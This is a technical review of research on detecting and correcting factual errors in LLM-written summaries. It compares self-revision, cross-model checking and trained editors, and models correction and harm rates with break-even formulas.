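Many systems use the same model to write, check and correct a text. In *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025) argue that this preserves the model's biases. If a model adds a drug to a patient's summary because similar patients usually receive it, it may accept the drug for the same reason when it checks the summary.

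The most direct evidence comes from the clinical study by Seethakantha and colleagues. Besides the revisions guided by a detector, they had Llama 3.1 8B revise its own drafts without one, and clinicians counted the errors in each version.

| System | Unsupported statements | Contradictions | Total | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 21 | 8 | 29 | 3.23 |
| Revised without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 | 4.20 |
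| Revised with MedCat, which matches medical terms | 24 | 1 | 25 | 4.13 |
| Revised with a prompted checklist of clinical errors | 17 | 5 | 22 | 3.95 |

Unaided revision removed most of the contradictions, so Llama could find some of its own mistakes. But the revision added about as many errors as it removed, including five more unsupported medications. The higher relevance rating suggests that this happened because Llama used the revision to add content, some of it unsupported. The last row also complicates the objection, because its detector was itself a prompted language model. The improvement may therefore come from precise instructions about what to look for as much as from an independent view.

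In *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), self-revision again mainly added content. The system rates each summary from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and revises it up to three times if any rating is below 4. People who compared the first and revised versions preferred the revision for coverage in 97% of cases, for accuracy in 62% and for clarity in 46%. On CNN articles, the average accuracy rating of the weak summaries rose from 3.20 to 4.25. These ratings are likely to overstate the gain, because they appear to come from the same kind of model evaluation that guides the revision, and because the system returns the version with the best ratings after three failed attempts.

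*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, by Yuan and Zhang (2025), compared this kind of refinement with a single prompt. They had GPT-4.1 summarize 100 documents from each of eight datasets. When the prompt included no examples, refinement was one of the two best methods for overlap with the reference summaries, but it was also among the methods that scored lower on faithfulness than the single prompt.

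In the same study, a GPT-based evaluator gave five sets of GPT summaries average faithfulness ratings of 4.96 to 4.99 out of 5, while people gave them 3.98 to 4.42. A critic this lenient would send hardly any drafts back for editing. The study includes no summaries from other model families, so it can't show whether the evaluator was lenient with all summaries or favored those from its own family. In the SummEdits experiment, by contrast, model and human ratings agreed closely, but that test covered only ten examples, and the two editors' results often differed obviously in quality.

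Language models also have trouble checking summaries of long sources. On scientific papers averaging about 27,000 words, Nguyen and colleagues found that accuracy ratings from the best combination of language models correlated with human judgments at 0.40, while ratings from SummaC, an entailment method from 2022, correlated at 0.70.

### Other models and other evidence

The method proposed by Goel and colleagues, FINCH-ZK, checks a model's answer against answers from other models. It rewords the question in several ways, puts the versions to different models and splits the original answer into sentences. A judge model then compares each sentence bᵢ with each sampled answer sⱼ and assigns 0 if they agree, 1 if they conflict and 0.5 if it can't tell. The sentence's score is a weighted average:

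score(bᵢ) = Σⱼ wⱼ · score(bᵢ, sⱼ) / Σⱼ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight given to answer sⱼ. Suppose that four answers have equal weight, and three conflict with a sentence while one is unclear about it. The score is 3.5/4, or about 0.88. Another model rewrites the sentences with high scores and then smooths the whole answer.

The group measured detection on 847 questions and answers with human labels, using F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are wrong with the share of wrong items that the method flags. Drawing samples from several models instead of only Claude 4 Sonnet raised F1 only slightly, from 62.0 to 65.1 for whole answers and from 48.5 to 49.2 for single sentences. More than half of the sentences that the full method flagged were correct, which gives the editor many chances to introduce errors.

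The corrected answers were nonetheless better on average. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75.8%, a gain of eight questions, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 68.2% to 76.8%. An earlier method that compares several answers from one model did not improve Claude's accuracy but raised Llama's to 75.8%, two questions fewer than with correction.

None of these tests involved summaries. Agreement among models is a substitute for evidence when there is no document to check, but several models could agree on the 2016 election date without finding it in the article. For summaries, it makes more sense to have the second model read the source.

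Xie and Ni do that in their 2026 system for news summaries, and add evidence from the web. Qwen-Plus extracts up to ten claims from a summary. For each claim, the system collects the first 2,000 characters of the source, the introductions of three Wikipedia articles, and five web search results. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat then each rate from 0 to 1 how strongly this evidence contradicts the claim. If their average rating is above 0.5, Qwen-Plus plans a correction and changes as few words as possible. The process runs for up to three rounds and takes about a minute per summary.

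The averaging makes the system cautious. If one model gives a claim a 0.9 rating for being wrong and the other gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the claim stays. Mixing the sources of evidence has a similar effect, since support from Wikipedia can offset the absence of support in the article.

Xie and Ni tested their system on 100 SummEdits summaries, 43 faithful and 57 with an error. It left all 43 faithful summaries unchanged, but with so few cases, the true rate at which it harms faithful summaries could be as high as about 7%. On the other 57, the factuality score rose only from 67 to 69 and the estimated rate of contradiction fell from 72% to 69%, so most of the errors remained. With Llama 3.3 70B in place of Qwen-Plus, the system made no edits. Xie and Ni present the two models' similar scores as a sign of robustness, but a system that never edits would score nearly the same.

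They also report a lead of 22 points in factuality over RARR with Bing. They took RARR's score of 60 from the earlier study, which used different scoring and a different sample. Under their own scoring, the unedited drafts already scored 81 and the edited ones 82, so editing accounts for only 1 point of the lead.

Three human raters saw a larger benefit. On 50 summaries, the average rating for factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5. That is a gain of 18 points across all the summaries, and since no summary can gain more than 4, at least five must have improved. This is hard to reconcile with the tiny changes in the automatic scores, unless the few edits fixed very serious errors or the raters sometimes gave different ratings to identical texts.

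### Damage to text that was already right

Most models edit more readily than that system. *CLFEC* (2026) measured how much models change Chinese professional writing when asked to correct its language and facts. Texts with factual errors needed 0.33 edits per 100 characters. DeepSeek-V3.2, given retrieved evidence, made 1.15 edits per 100 characters in texts that had no errors. It made considerably fewer unnecessary edits when it worked as an agent.

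A weak editor can also make a stronger writer's work worse. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), a study of literary translation, Qwen2.5-14B lowered the quality score of a stronger model's drafts by about 10 points, from 86 to 76. A strong editor raised the score of the weak model's drafts by at least 18 points. The changes were spread across the whole text rather than concentrated on the words where the translating model's uncertainty was highest. If summaries behave the same way, a cheaper, weaker model is a poor choice for checking a stronger one, even though it would count as an independent checker.

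*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) gives the most detailed record of the damage editing can do. It tested a loop of checking and rewriting on answers about European heart guidelines. An audit of 160 claims found that only 59 were real hallucinations. The loop fully corrected 38 of the 59, made 8 vaguer and introduced new errors into 4, while most of the rest stayed unresolved. It also turned 15 correct claims into errors, because the checking model wrongly rejected them and the rewriting model changed them as instructed.

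In all four versions of the system, at least 85% of the loops ended with the checker accepting the answer. However, the final answers still contained 49 real errors among the claims that the checker had rejected, and the corrections had introduced 17 of these. Another 11 claims were medically defensible but had no support in the guidelines provided. The loop kept weakening their wording until the checker accepted them, which made the answers safer but less informative.

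## Why editors trained on artificial errors miss real ones

A small trained editor runs much faster than a prompted language model, but it has to learn from pairs of a wrong summary and its correction. Few real pairs exist, so most developers make their own by adding errors to good summaries.

Such a pair can be bad in two ways. The damaged summary that the editor receives may contain errors unlike those in real drafts, which is called train-test mismatch. The target that the editor learns to produce is usually a reference summary, which may itself be unfaithful. The two problems need separate fixes, and more realistic errors don't help if the targets are unfaithful.

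### One editor, two tests

In 2020, Cao and colleagues tested their editor on artificial and real errors. For the artificial test, they used 11,490 CNN/DailyMail references and swapped a name, number, date or pronoun in about half of them. For the real test, they used 503 summaries from various neural summarizers, which annotators had already labeled faithful or unfaithful.

| | Artificial test | Real drafts |
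|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful summaries | 5,780 | 62 |
| – changed by the editor | 95% | 31% (19) |
| – corrected | 62.13% | 17.74% (11) |
| Faithful summaries | 5,710 | 441 |
| – changed by the editor | 26.27% | 8.8% (39) |
| – made unfaithful | not measured | 1.13% (5) |

In the artificial test, a correction counted only if it matched the original reference word for word. For the real drafts, the group read each summary and judged whether it was now faithful. The artificial test was therefore stricter, and the true gap is probably wider than the table suggests. The correction rate on real drafts is uncertain because only 62 were unfaithful, but even a generous estimate puts it at about 29%.

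The editor's main weakness was error detection. It changed nearly all the artificially damaged summaries but fewer than a third of the unfaithful real ones. When it made a change, it succeeded about as often on real errors (11 of 19, or 58%) as on artificial ones (65%).

Most of the editor's changes to faithful drafts were harmless, such as expanding "Slager" to "Michael Slager". But in a draft about the excitement over a new Dr. Seuss book, it inserted the title of an older Seuss book that the article also mentioned.

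A harm rate of 1.13% sounds negligible, but it applies to a much larger group. If u is the share of drafts that are unfaithful, editing changes the share of faithful summaries by

gain = 0.1774 × u − 0.0113 × (1 − u)

In this test u was 12.3%, so the gain was 1.2 percentage points, or six summaries out of 503. If the two rates stayed the same, the gain would disappear once fewer than about 6% of drafts were unfaithful.

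### How real errors differ

Cao's group blamed the low correction rate on the artificial training errors, which did not cover the variety of mistakes summarizers make. Goyal and Durrett examined this mismatch in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*. They sorted errors by whether they concerned a name or number, an event, or some other noun phrase, and by whether they were intrinsic or extrinsic.

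In 100 summaries that BART generated for XSum articles, 60% of the errors were extrinsic. On CNN/DailyMail, most errors were intrinsic and concerned events. They often occurred because the summarizer had shortened a sentence or merged two. One summary placed two boys "in critical condition at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but they were in a hospital after a trip there.

Swapping names and numbers produces few errors of either kind. In Cao's method, the wrong name, number or date always comes from the source, so the training data contains no invented ones. Goyal and Durrett built a similar set of artificial errors and found that almost all of its intrinsic event errors were swapped pronouns. They also took the tenth-best paraphrase from a paraphrasing model and treated any new information in it as an error, but those errors did not match the real ones either.

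They then trained three kinds of detector on each set. The table shows balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%.

| Training data | Real CNN/DailyMail errors | Real XSum errors |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps and similar changes | 72.3–76.7% | 50.9–53.6% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 64.4–72.1% | 51.6–54.2% |
| 2,000 XSum summaries with human labels | 55.9% at best | 65.6–78.7% |

The detectors scored above 90% on new artificial errors of the kind they had trained on, but this training was almost no help on real XSum errors. Although these models only detect errors, detection is also the step at which Cao's editor failed.

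The last row suggests that training on real errors does not always work. Detectors trained on human-labeled XSum summaries did little better than chance on CNN/DailyMail, where summarizers make different mistakes. An editor may therefore need new training examples for each dataset, and perhaps for each generation of summarizers.

### When the target is unfaithful

Slot-filling editors, which restore blanked-out names and numbers, need no artificial errors. But when the source lacks the missing detail, like the "2016" in the Goldsmith reference, the editor learns to guess.

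Fabbri et al. and Choubey et al. each trained two versions of such an editor, one on all of XSum and one on only the pairs whose reference summary mentions no names missing from the source. Fabbri et al.'s clean subset had about 52,000 pairs, a quarter of the dataset. Both groups used their editors on summaries drafted by BART.

| XSum summaries | Entity precision, Fabbri | Entity recall, Fabbri | Entity precision, Choubey | Entity recall, Choubey |
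|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.59 | 55.02 | 63.82 | 53.66 |
| Editor trained on all pairs | 61.96 | 54.51 | 62.36 | 53.93 |
| Editor trained on clean pairs | 74.26 | 45.20 | 72.98 | 45.72 |

Training on all the pairs made almost no difference in one study and slightly lowered precision in the other, although Fabbri's version changed 40% of the drafts. The editor was useful only after the developers filtered its own training data.

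Entity precision also overstates the clean editor's gain, because the editor learned to fill blanks with names from the source, which raises the score whether or not they are the right names. In Choubey's tests, the share of summaries whose grammatical links were all supported rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, but an entailment score and QAFactEval both fell very slightly. The editor may have replaced many extrinsic errors with intrinsic ones.

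Both groups used a BART model that can fill a blank with any name. The original SpanFact can only copy from the source, so noisy references may harm it less. On CNN/DailyMail, where the source articles support nearly all names in the references, filtering the editor's data made little difference.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization via Data Distillation*, filtered more strictly. Their editor, FactCloze, fills blanked-out names and noun phrases from left to right, so each answer can take the earlier ones into account. They kept a training pair only if it passed three detectors: dependency-arc entailment, SummaC and ClozE, which checks whether a model would fill the blanks the same way. They also reused some discarded pairs whose references shared little wording with the source, replacing the details in those references with an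 "unknown" marker so the editor could learn to raise an alert when it has no good answer.

They tested FactCloze on FRANK, the collection of labeled summaries from several systems. The table shows two scores that were not used in the filtering, both on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Editor and training data | QAFactEval, CNN/DailyMail | FactCC, CNN/DailyMail | QAFactEval, XSum | FactCC, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
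| Unedited | 60.0 | 71.3 | 4.7 | 22.2 |
| BART, all pairs | 54.7 | 62.5 | 15.9 | 27.7 |
| BART, filtered pairs | 62.8 | 72.6 | 16.6 | 28.2 |
| T5, all pairs | 64.6 | 73.6 | 8.9 | 25.1 |
| T5, filtered pairs | 65.5 | 77.7 | 8.9 | 25.1 |

Here the editors improved XSum summaries even without filtering, and filtering added little. The drafts were different from those in the slot-filling experiments, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. FRANK's XSum summaries come from networks older than BART, and BART's guesses may well be better than what those networks wrote. An editor trained on the same noisy references has no such advantage when BART also wrote the draft.

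On CNN/DailyMail, filtering turned the BART version from harmful to slightly helpful. That version regenerates the whole sentence, while the T5 version generates only the missing words and so has fewer chances to make the summary worse.

### More realistic artificial errors

Balachandran and colleagues tried to fix the mismatch between artificial and real errors by training their editor, FactEdit, on more plausible errors from a language model, including wrong verbs. They generated about 724,000 damaged examples for XSum and 1.2 million for CNN/DailyMail. The targets were still ordinary reference summaries, which the group does not describe filtering.

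FactEdit seemed to work very well on the four older XSum summarizers in FRANK. By the group's dependency-arc score, the share of faithful summaries from one of them rose from 5.7% to 40.0%, and the average gain across the four was about 31 points. But on BART's XSum drafts, the share barely changed, from 20.03% to 20.13%. Two people rated 20 edited summaries and gave FactEdit 3.33 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.10 for an editor trained on Cao's swaps. They did not rate the unedited drafts, so the ratings do not show whether either editor helped.

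Hu and colleagues later retested FactEdit on FRANK and found almost no effect. On XSum, four of the five faithfulness scores matched those of the unedited drafts to four decimal places, and the fifth differed by 0.0001. But ROUGE-1 fell from 0.294 to 0.266, so the text must have changed. The group may have computed the faithfulness scores on the unedited drafts by mistake. In their human check, which is more informative, FactEdit improved 8 of 100 summaries and fully corrected only 1.

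Even that count is in doubt, because Li's group, which shares several members with Hu's, also checked about 100 XSum summaries from FRANK by hand and reported that FactEdit fully corrected 16.84% of them. One sample may have been harder, or one set of annotators stricter. The group also ran FactEdit on drafts from BART, where it lowered all five automatic faithfulness scores on CNN/DailyMail and three of the five on XSum. FactEdit's large gains on older systems therefore don't seem to extend to better drafts.

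Training on artificial errors can work much better than this. Fabbri's group retrained the hospital reviser on news and ran it on the 503 real summaries from Cao's test. They then ran CompEdit on the few edited summaries that still had unsupported names. The number of unfaithful summaries fell from 62 to 30, so at least 32 of the 62 (52%) were corrected. Cao's editor had only reduced the number to 56.

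The editor had learned only from artificial errors, but a trained model had created them. The editor could also rewrite whole sentences, and the program chose the best of several candidates. The study does not separate these causes. It also reports only totals, so the harm rate is unknown. Still, the result shows that an editor can learn to fix many real errors by training only on artificial ones.

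### Using the summarizer's own mistakes

Developers can collect a summarizer's real errors instead of imitating them. For each XSum training article, Chaudhury and colleagues had Pegasus write ten summaries with varying amounts of randomness. A scoring model ranked them for faithfulness, and if the best and worst differed enough, the pair became a training example. A second Pegasus model learned to turn the worst summary into the best one. This addresses both problems, since the errors are the summarizer's own and the targets are not reference summaries.

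The results were mixed. With SummaC as the scorer, the editor raised the FactGraph score of Pegasus's drafts from 19.3 to 25.1 and the FactCC score from 32.6 to 34.5, with almost no loss of ROUGE. But the ANLI entailment score fell from 75.9 to 71.3, and a question-answering score fell from 7.1 to 5.5. Even the editor trained on pairs selected with ANLI lowered the ANLI score, to 67.3. No one rated the edited summaries by hand, so it is unclear which scores to believe.

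The best of ten summaries may also be unfaithful, as all six of BART's top summaries of the Manchester article were. The worst of ten random samples may contain cruder errors than a summarizer's usual drafts.

The 2025 editors HAD and FRED still learn from errors that developers insert on purpose. In 2026, Seethakantha's group built preference pairs from Llama's own drafts. These pairs are closer to the training data an editor needs, and could be used to train one if the revisions are reliable.

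### Learning from human corrections

For *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022) paid crowd workers to check 2,561 of Pegasus's XSum summaries. The workers found errors in 71.1% of them, explained the errors and corrected them with as few changes as possible. They mostly removed or replaced information. Extrinsic errors more often required removal, which an editor trained on swaps doesn't learn because it only sees errors fixed by replacement.

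The group fine-tuned T0pp, an 11-billion-parameter model, on just 701 unfaithful summaries and their corrections. They tested it on other summaries that the workers had found unfaithful.

| Summaries | Dependency-arc score | QAFactEval |
|---|---|---|
| Pegasus drafts | 0.704 | 1.837 |
| Edited by T0pp | 0.835 | 2.248 |
| Edited by T0pp, which also explains the error | 0.867 | 2.309 |
| Corrected by people | 0.905 | 2.550 |

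After training on a few hundred real corrections, the editor closed more than half the gap in these scores between the drafts and the human corrections. Every draft in this test contained an error, so the editor did not have to detect whether there was one. A smaller version, with 3 billion parameters, also had to decide which drafts to change. Across all the test summaries, it raised the QAFactEval score from 2.03 to 2.25, compared with 2.11 for CompEdit, which was trained on about 200,000 artificial examples. But CompEdit is a much smaller model, which may explain part of the difference.

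Human corrections are also flawed. The workers' agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.53 on whether a summary had any error and only 0.19 on whether it had an intrinsic one, so some targets probably still contain intrinsic errors.

In *Reference Matters*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2023) compared artificial and human training data. They had students check 4,000 machine-written summaries of everyday conversations from the SAMSum and DialogSum datasets. About 40% contained errors, which the students corrected.

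The group first used these corrections to test four automatic faithfulness scores, which hardly distinguished wrong summaries from their corrected versions. On SAMSum, the dependency-arc method gave both versions the same score in 97% of cases. QuestEval, which is based on question answering, scored the wrong version higher in 47% of cases and the corrected one higher in 30%. In Liu's study, however, automatic scores were clearly higher for the human corrections. The scores may work better on news, but claims about editors that rest on them alone deserve some suspicion.

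Gao's group therefore compared each edit with the students' edits. Precision (P) is the share of the editor's changes that match a student's, and recall (R) is the share of the students' changes that the editor also made. The combined score gives precision more weight, to penalize needless edits:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

If a student made four changes and the editor made two, one of which matches a change by the student, P is 0.5, R is 0.25 and the score is 0.42, or 42 on the scale below. The group trained one model on artificial swaps (about 40,000 for SAMSum or 35,000 for DialogSum), a second on 1,200 human-checked summaries, and a third on the swaps followed by the human-checked summaries.

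| Model and dataset | Artificial only | Human only | Artificial, then human |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, SAMSum | 4.2 | 5.6 | 13.0 |
| Pegasus, SAMSum | 9.5 | 2.2 | 10.8 |
| T5, SAMSum | 8.9 | 4.7 | 15.7 |
| BART, DialogSum | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Pegasus, DialogSum | 10.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| T5, DialogSum | 7.9 | 3.0 | 8.3 |

All of these scores are low, partly because a valid correction that differs from the student's counts as a mistake. Using both kinds of data worked best in four of the six cases. Human data alone usually did worse than swaps, but only about 500 of the 1,200 summaries contained an error. In Liu's study, 701 corrections were enough for a large gain, perhaps because T0pp is much larger than these models.

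Gao and colleagues also tried FactEdit's method of creating errors. On SAMSum, it did worse than simple swaps for Pegasus and T5, but slightly better for BART. After further training on human corrections, all three models did better if they had first been trained on swaps.

The effect of training examples is clearest when results are separated by error type. On SAMSum, only editors trained on number swaps corrected any wrong numbers. T5 corrected no wrong verbs when trained on swaps alone, but its score for verbs rose to 13.8 when it was also trained on human corrections. None of these editors fixed a wrong negation, whether trained with or without human corrections.

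## How far the draft limits the edited summary

Three numbers determine how many summaries are faithful after editing: the share f of drafts that are already faithful, the editor's harm rate h and its correction rate c. A share 1 − h of the faithful drafts stay faithful, and the editor fixes a share c of the others, so

faithful share after editing = f(1 − h) + (1 − f)c

When Cao and colleagues tested their editor on real drafts, c was 0.1774 and h was 0.0113. The table applies these rates to 1,000 drafts from three summarizers. The second row matches the drafts in their test, and the other two are hypothetical.

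| Faithful drafts | Drafts the editor spoils | Drafts the editor fixes | Faithful summaries after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 124 | 421 |
| 877 | 10 | 22 | 889 |
| 970 | 11 | 5 | 964 |

Editing raises the share of faithful summaries from 30% to 42.1% for the weakest summarizer but lowers it from 97% to 96.4% for the strongest. Only 30 of the strongest summarizer's 1,000 drafts need fixing, and the editor could make any of the other 970 unfaithful.

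Editing has no net effect when the editor spoils as many drafts as it fixes, so that fh = (1 − f)c. Solving for f gives the break-even point:

f = c / (c + h) = 0.1774 / (0.1774 + 0.0113) = 0.94

If more than 94% of drafts are faithful, this editor does more harm than good. That estimate rests on only 11 corrected drafts and 5 spoiled ones, so the true break-even point could be anywhere from about 78% to 99%.

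The same formula can be written as

faithful share after editing = c + (1 − h − c)f

The factor 1 − h − c is the share of a difference in draft faithfulness that remains after editing. For Cao's editor it is 0.81, so a summarizer that produces ten more faithful drafts per hundred than another is still about eight ahead after editing. A better editor reduces this lead. The two editors that Fabbri and colleagues ran in sequence on the same drafts cut the number of unfaithful summaries from 62 to 30. If they also spoiled five faithful drafts, they must have fixed 37 of the 62, or 60%. The factor would then be 0.39, and a lead of ten would shrink to about four.

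### Why a low harm rate matters more for good drafts

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) distinguishes a language model's ability to keep right answers from its ability to correct wrong ones. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, applies the same distinction to any step in which a model revises an answer. Revision increases the number of right answers only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is larger than h × f/(1 − f), where f is the share of first answers that are right and h is the share of those that revision spoils. The multiplier f/(1 − f) is 3 when 75% of the first answers are right and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a reviser that spoils more than one in 19 right answers lowers the total number of right answers, even if it corrects every wrong one.

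Reitich applies this to published results for GPT-4 on 200 school math problems. The model got 191 right at first and 183 right after reviewing its own answers, so the review must have changed at least eight right answers to wrong ones. The totals don't show how many of the nine originally wrong answers it fixed, which could be any number from none to all.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted how often 29 open-weight models fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones when they reconsidered without new evidence. On BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, reconsidering lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases. Llama 3.1 70B fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. It had started with 89% of its answers right, above its break-even point of about 87%, where fixed and spoiled answers would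 cancel out. Olmo 3.1 32B fixed only 20.7% of its wrong answers but spoiled just 1.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy rose by 1.7 points because it started at 86%, below its break-even point of near 94%.

A detector that selects which drafts to edit lowers the harm rate, but it also lowers the correction rate. Suppose a detector sends 80% of the unfaithful drafts and 20% of the faithful ones to Cao's editor, which works as well on them as before. The correction rate falls to 0.142 and the harm rate to 0.0023, so the break-even point rises to 98%. The strongest summarizer in the first table improves from 970 faithful summaries to 972. The weakest reaches only 399, compared with 421 when the editor edits every draft.

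### The rates change with the drafts

The formula is exact for the set of drafts used to measure both rates. Applying it to another summarizer assumes that the rates stay the same, but they often change.

In one of Reitich's experiments, two models each solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after reading the other's solutions. Mistral corrected 80% of its wrong answers and got 6% of its right ones wrong, raising its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%. Llama 3.2 corrected 40% of its wrong answers but got 27% of its right ones wrong, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Reitich concludes that such rates are specific to the combination of task, model, instructions and input. In Zhang's study, prompts that pushed models harder to change their answers added more errors than corrections.

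Better drafts may also contain errors that are harder to fix. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked three older models to correct their own mistakes on math problems. DeepSeek, which had solved 94% of the problems, fixed 16.7% of its errors. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, which had solved 66% and 70%, fixed 27% and 29%. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer calculation errors, so their remaining errors more often come from misunderstanding the problem. But the evidence is weak, because DeepSeek made only 30 errors and its true correction rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%. If the pattern holds for summaries, editors will improve good summarizers' drafts less than the formula predicts.

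Balachandran and colleagues' evaluation of their editor, FactEdit, comes closest to a direct test on summaries. They ran it on CNN/DailyMail drafts from five summarizers and used the dependency-arc detector to classify which summaries were faithful.

| Summarizer | Faithful drafts (%) | Faithful after editing every draft (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 29.7 | 48.0 |
| Bottom-Up | 70.3 | 76.0 |
| BART | 72.6 | 78.9 |
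| BertSum | 82.3 | 79.4 |
| Pointer-Generator | 93.1 | 90.3 |

FactEdit helped the three weaker summarizers and made the two stronger ones worse, so its break-even point seems to lie between 73% and 82%. If its correction and harm rates were the same for every summarizer, all five results would fall on a straight line. A line through the first and last rows implies a correction rate of 28%, a harm rate of 5% and a break-even point of 85%. At those rates, BertSum would have risen slightly to 83.1%, but it fell to 79.4%. This could be chance, since the percentages suggest about 175 summaries per system, and BertSum's loss would then amount to five summaries. The detector also makes mistakes, so the true rates may be quite different.

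Assuming fixed rates also probably makes repeated editing look better than it is, because an editor that misses an error in the first round will often miss it again. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that under fixed rates, repeated revision moves any starting accuracy toward c/(c + h). With Cao's rates, a summarizer that starts at 30% would reach 71.5% after the five rounds that Lee and colleagues set as their maximum.

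### What the permitted edits can fix

Even a perfect editor cannot fix every draft if it may only replace names and numbers or only delete. The correctable share, k, is the share of unfaithful drafts that someone could make fully faithful with the permitted edits. If the editor fixes all of these and spoils nothing,

highest possible faithful share = f + (1 − f)k

Hu and colleagues estimated k by hand. They tried to correct 100 unfaithful XSum summaries from FRANK, first by only replacing entities, then by only pruning phrases, and then by doing both. The last column of the table shows the ceiling for a summarizer whose drafts are faithful 30% of the time.

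| Permitted edits | Improved | Fully corrected | Highest possible faithful share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing entities | 47 | 21 | 44.7 |
| Pruning | 73 | 48 | 63.6 |
| Both | 82 | 60 | 72.0 |

Pruning fixed more than twice as many summaries as replacement. This makes sense for XSum, where most errors are extrinsic and the source often has no correct detail to substitute. An editor that only swaps names would leave more than half of this summarizer's output unfaithful, even with the best choice of names.

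Many summaries could be improved but not fully corrected, because they contained several errors. If a draft has three errors and the permitted edits can fix each one 70% of the time, independently, the chance of fixing all three is 0.7³, or 34%. Other summaries shared only a few keywords with the article, and the group considered them impossible to correct.

The automatic editors fell far short of these ceilings. Hu's group tested five earlier ones on the same 100 summaries, and none fully corrected more than one. The group's own pruning method corrected three, or three to six when it ran after one of the other editors. At a correction rate of 6%, the faithful share would rise only from 30% to 34.2%, even if no faithful summary were damaged.

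People could fix 60 of these summaries by replacing and pruning, but the best automatic combination fixed only a tenth as many. These editors fell short mainly because they didn't find the right edit, so allowing more kinds of edits would not have helped much by itself. The limit on what replacing and pruning can fix would matter more for an editor that found most of the errors.

The group calls the manual results an upper bound, but they apply only to this sample. With 100 summaries, the true correctable share for both operations could be from about 50% to 69%. The drafts also came from older networks, which often made several mistakes in one sentence. A summarizer that makes one mistake at a time would probably have a higher correctable share.

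### Important content that the draft left out

An edited summary can be fully faithful and still leave out the main news. In one of Fabbri's examples, BART's draft says that rescue workers in Indonesia are looking for more than 20 people feared dead after Mount Sinabung erupted on Saturday. The reviser removed the number, and CompEdit then removed the day. The result says only that workers are searching for more victims who may have been killed when the volcano erupted. The article says that the victims had been farming near the volcano and that hot gas and ash clouds may have killed or burned others, but the edited versions omit these details because the draft did.

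A draft about the wrong event is an extreme case. Suppose a summarizer reads the Goldsmith article and writes "Boris Johnson has won the London mayoral election". A pruning editor might reduce this to "Boris Johnson is mayor of London". The article supports the new sentence, so the editor's correction rate goes up, but a reader would learn nothing about Goldsmith's selection as a candidate.

*ReFeed* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2025) measures how much content editors lose and how much they can restore. Nine summarizers wrote the test summaries, and Llama 3.1 8B edited them in every case. Faithfulness in the table is the percentage of a summary's sentences without factual errors, and completeness is the percentage of the source's key facts that the summary includes. GPT-4o judged both.

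| Editing method | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 46.4 |
| ACUEval, which corrects factual errors | 80.8 | 43.8 |
| DCR, which corrects factual errors | 81.2 | 42.8 |
| Llama with a list of missing key facts | 80.4 | 62.0 |
| ReFeed, with lists of errors, missing facts and unnecessary sentences | 82.7 | 60.0 |

The two methods that only correct errors made summaries less complete, but the editor could add missing facts from the source when given a list of them. The list even improved faithfulness almost as much as the methods designed to improve it, perhaps partly because each correct sentence the editor adds raises the percentage of correct sentences.

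To make such a list, another model must read the source and decide what is important, which is a large part of writing a summary. Three postgraduate students judged a sample of the results. By their ratings, ReFeed raised faithfulness from 77.4% to 87.3% and completeness from 42.8% to 54.2%, so the edited summaries still lacked nearly half of the key facts.

Small trained editors seem to have particular trouble with insertions. When Gao and colleagues scored insertions, replacements and deletions separately, every editor whose training ended with human corrections scored zero on insertions for both datasets. The students who wrote those corrections were told to replace or delete and to change as little as possible, so the training data contained few insertions.

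### Rewriting weak and strong drafts

The reviser that Fabbri's group retrained on news may change anything in a draft, including its topic. The group ran the reviser on XSum drafts from five summarizers.

| Summarizer | Entity precision of drafts (%) | Entity precision after rewriting (%) | ROUGE-1 of drafts | ROUGE-1 after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BottomUp | 43.31 | 82.11 | 26.90 | 31.50 |
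| FASum | 71.01 | 83.26 | 30.27 | 32.76 |
| TConvS2S | 70.58 | 83.49 | 31.45 | 33.59 |
| UniLM | 60.63 | 76.01 | 42.13 | 40.73 |
| BART | 61.59 | 75.42 | 45.20 | 43.30 |

UniLM and BART were pretrained on large amounts of general text before they were trained on XSum, while BottomUp was not. BottomUp's summaries have by far the lowest entity precision before editing. Editing raises it to 82.11%, well above the 60.63% of UniLM's unedited summaries. But BottomUp's edited summaries have a ROUGE-1 score of only 31.50, compared with 42.13 for UniLM's unedited ones.

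Across all five systems, entity precision ranged from 43% to 71% before rewriting and from 75% to 83% afterward, so the original differences mostly disappeared. The ROUGE-1 scores also moved closer together, but the systems stayed in the same order. The draft therefore limits the choice of content much more than the accuracy of names and numbers.

Entity precision somewhat overstates how good the reviser is, because the program picks the candidate that scores highest on it. But the dependency-arc method shows a similar improvement. The share of supported links in BottomUp's summaries rose from 41% to 85% after revision, slightly above the 83% for UniLM's unedited drafts.

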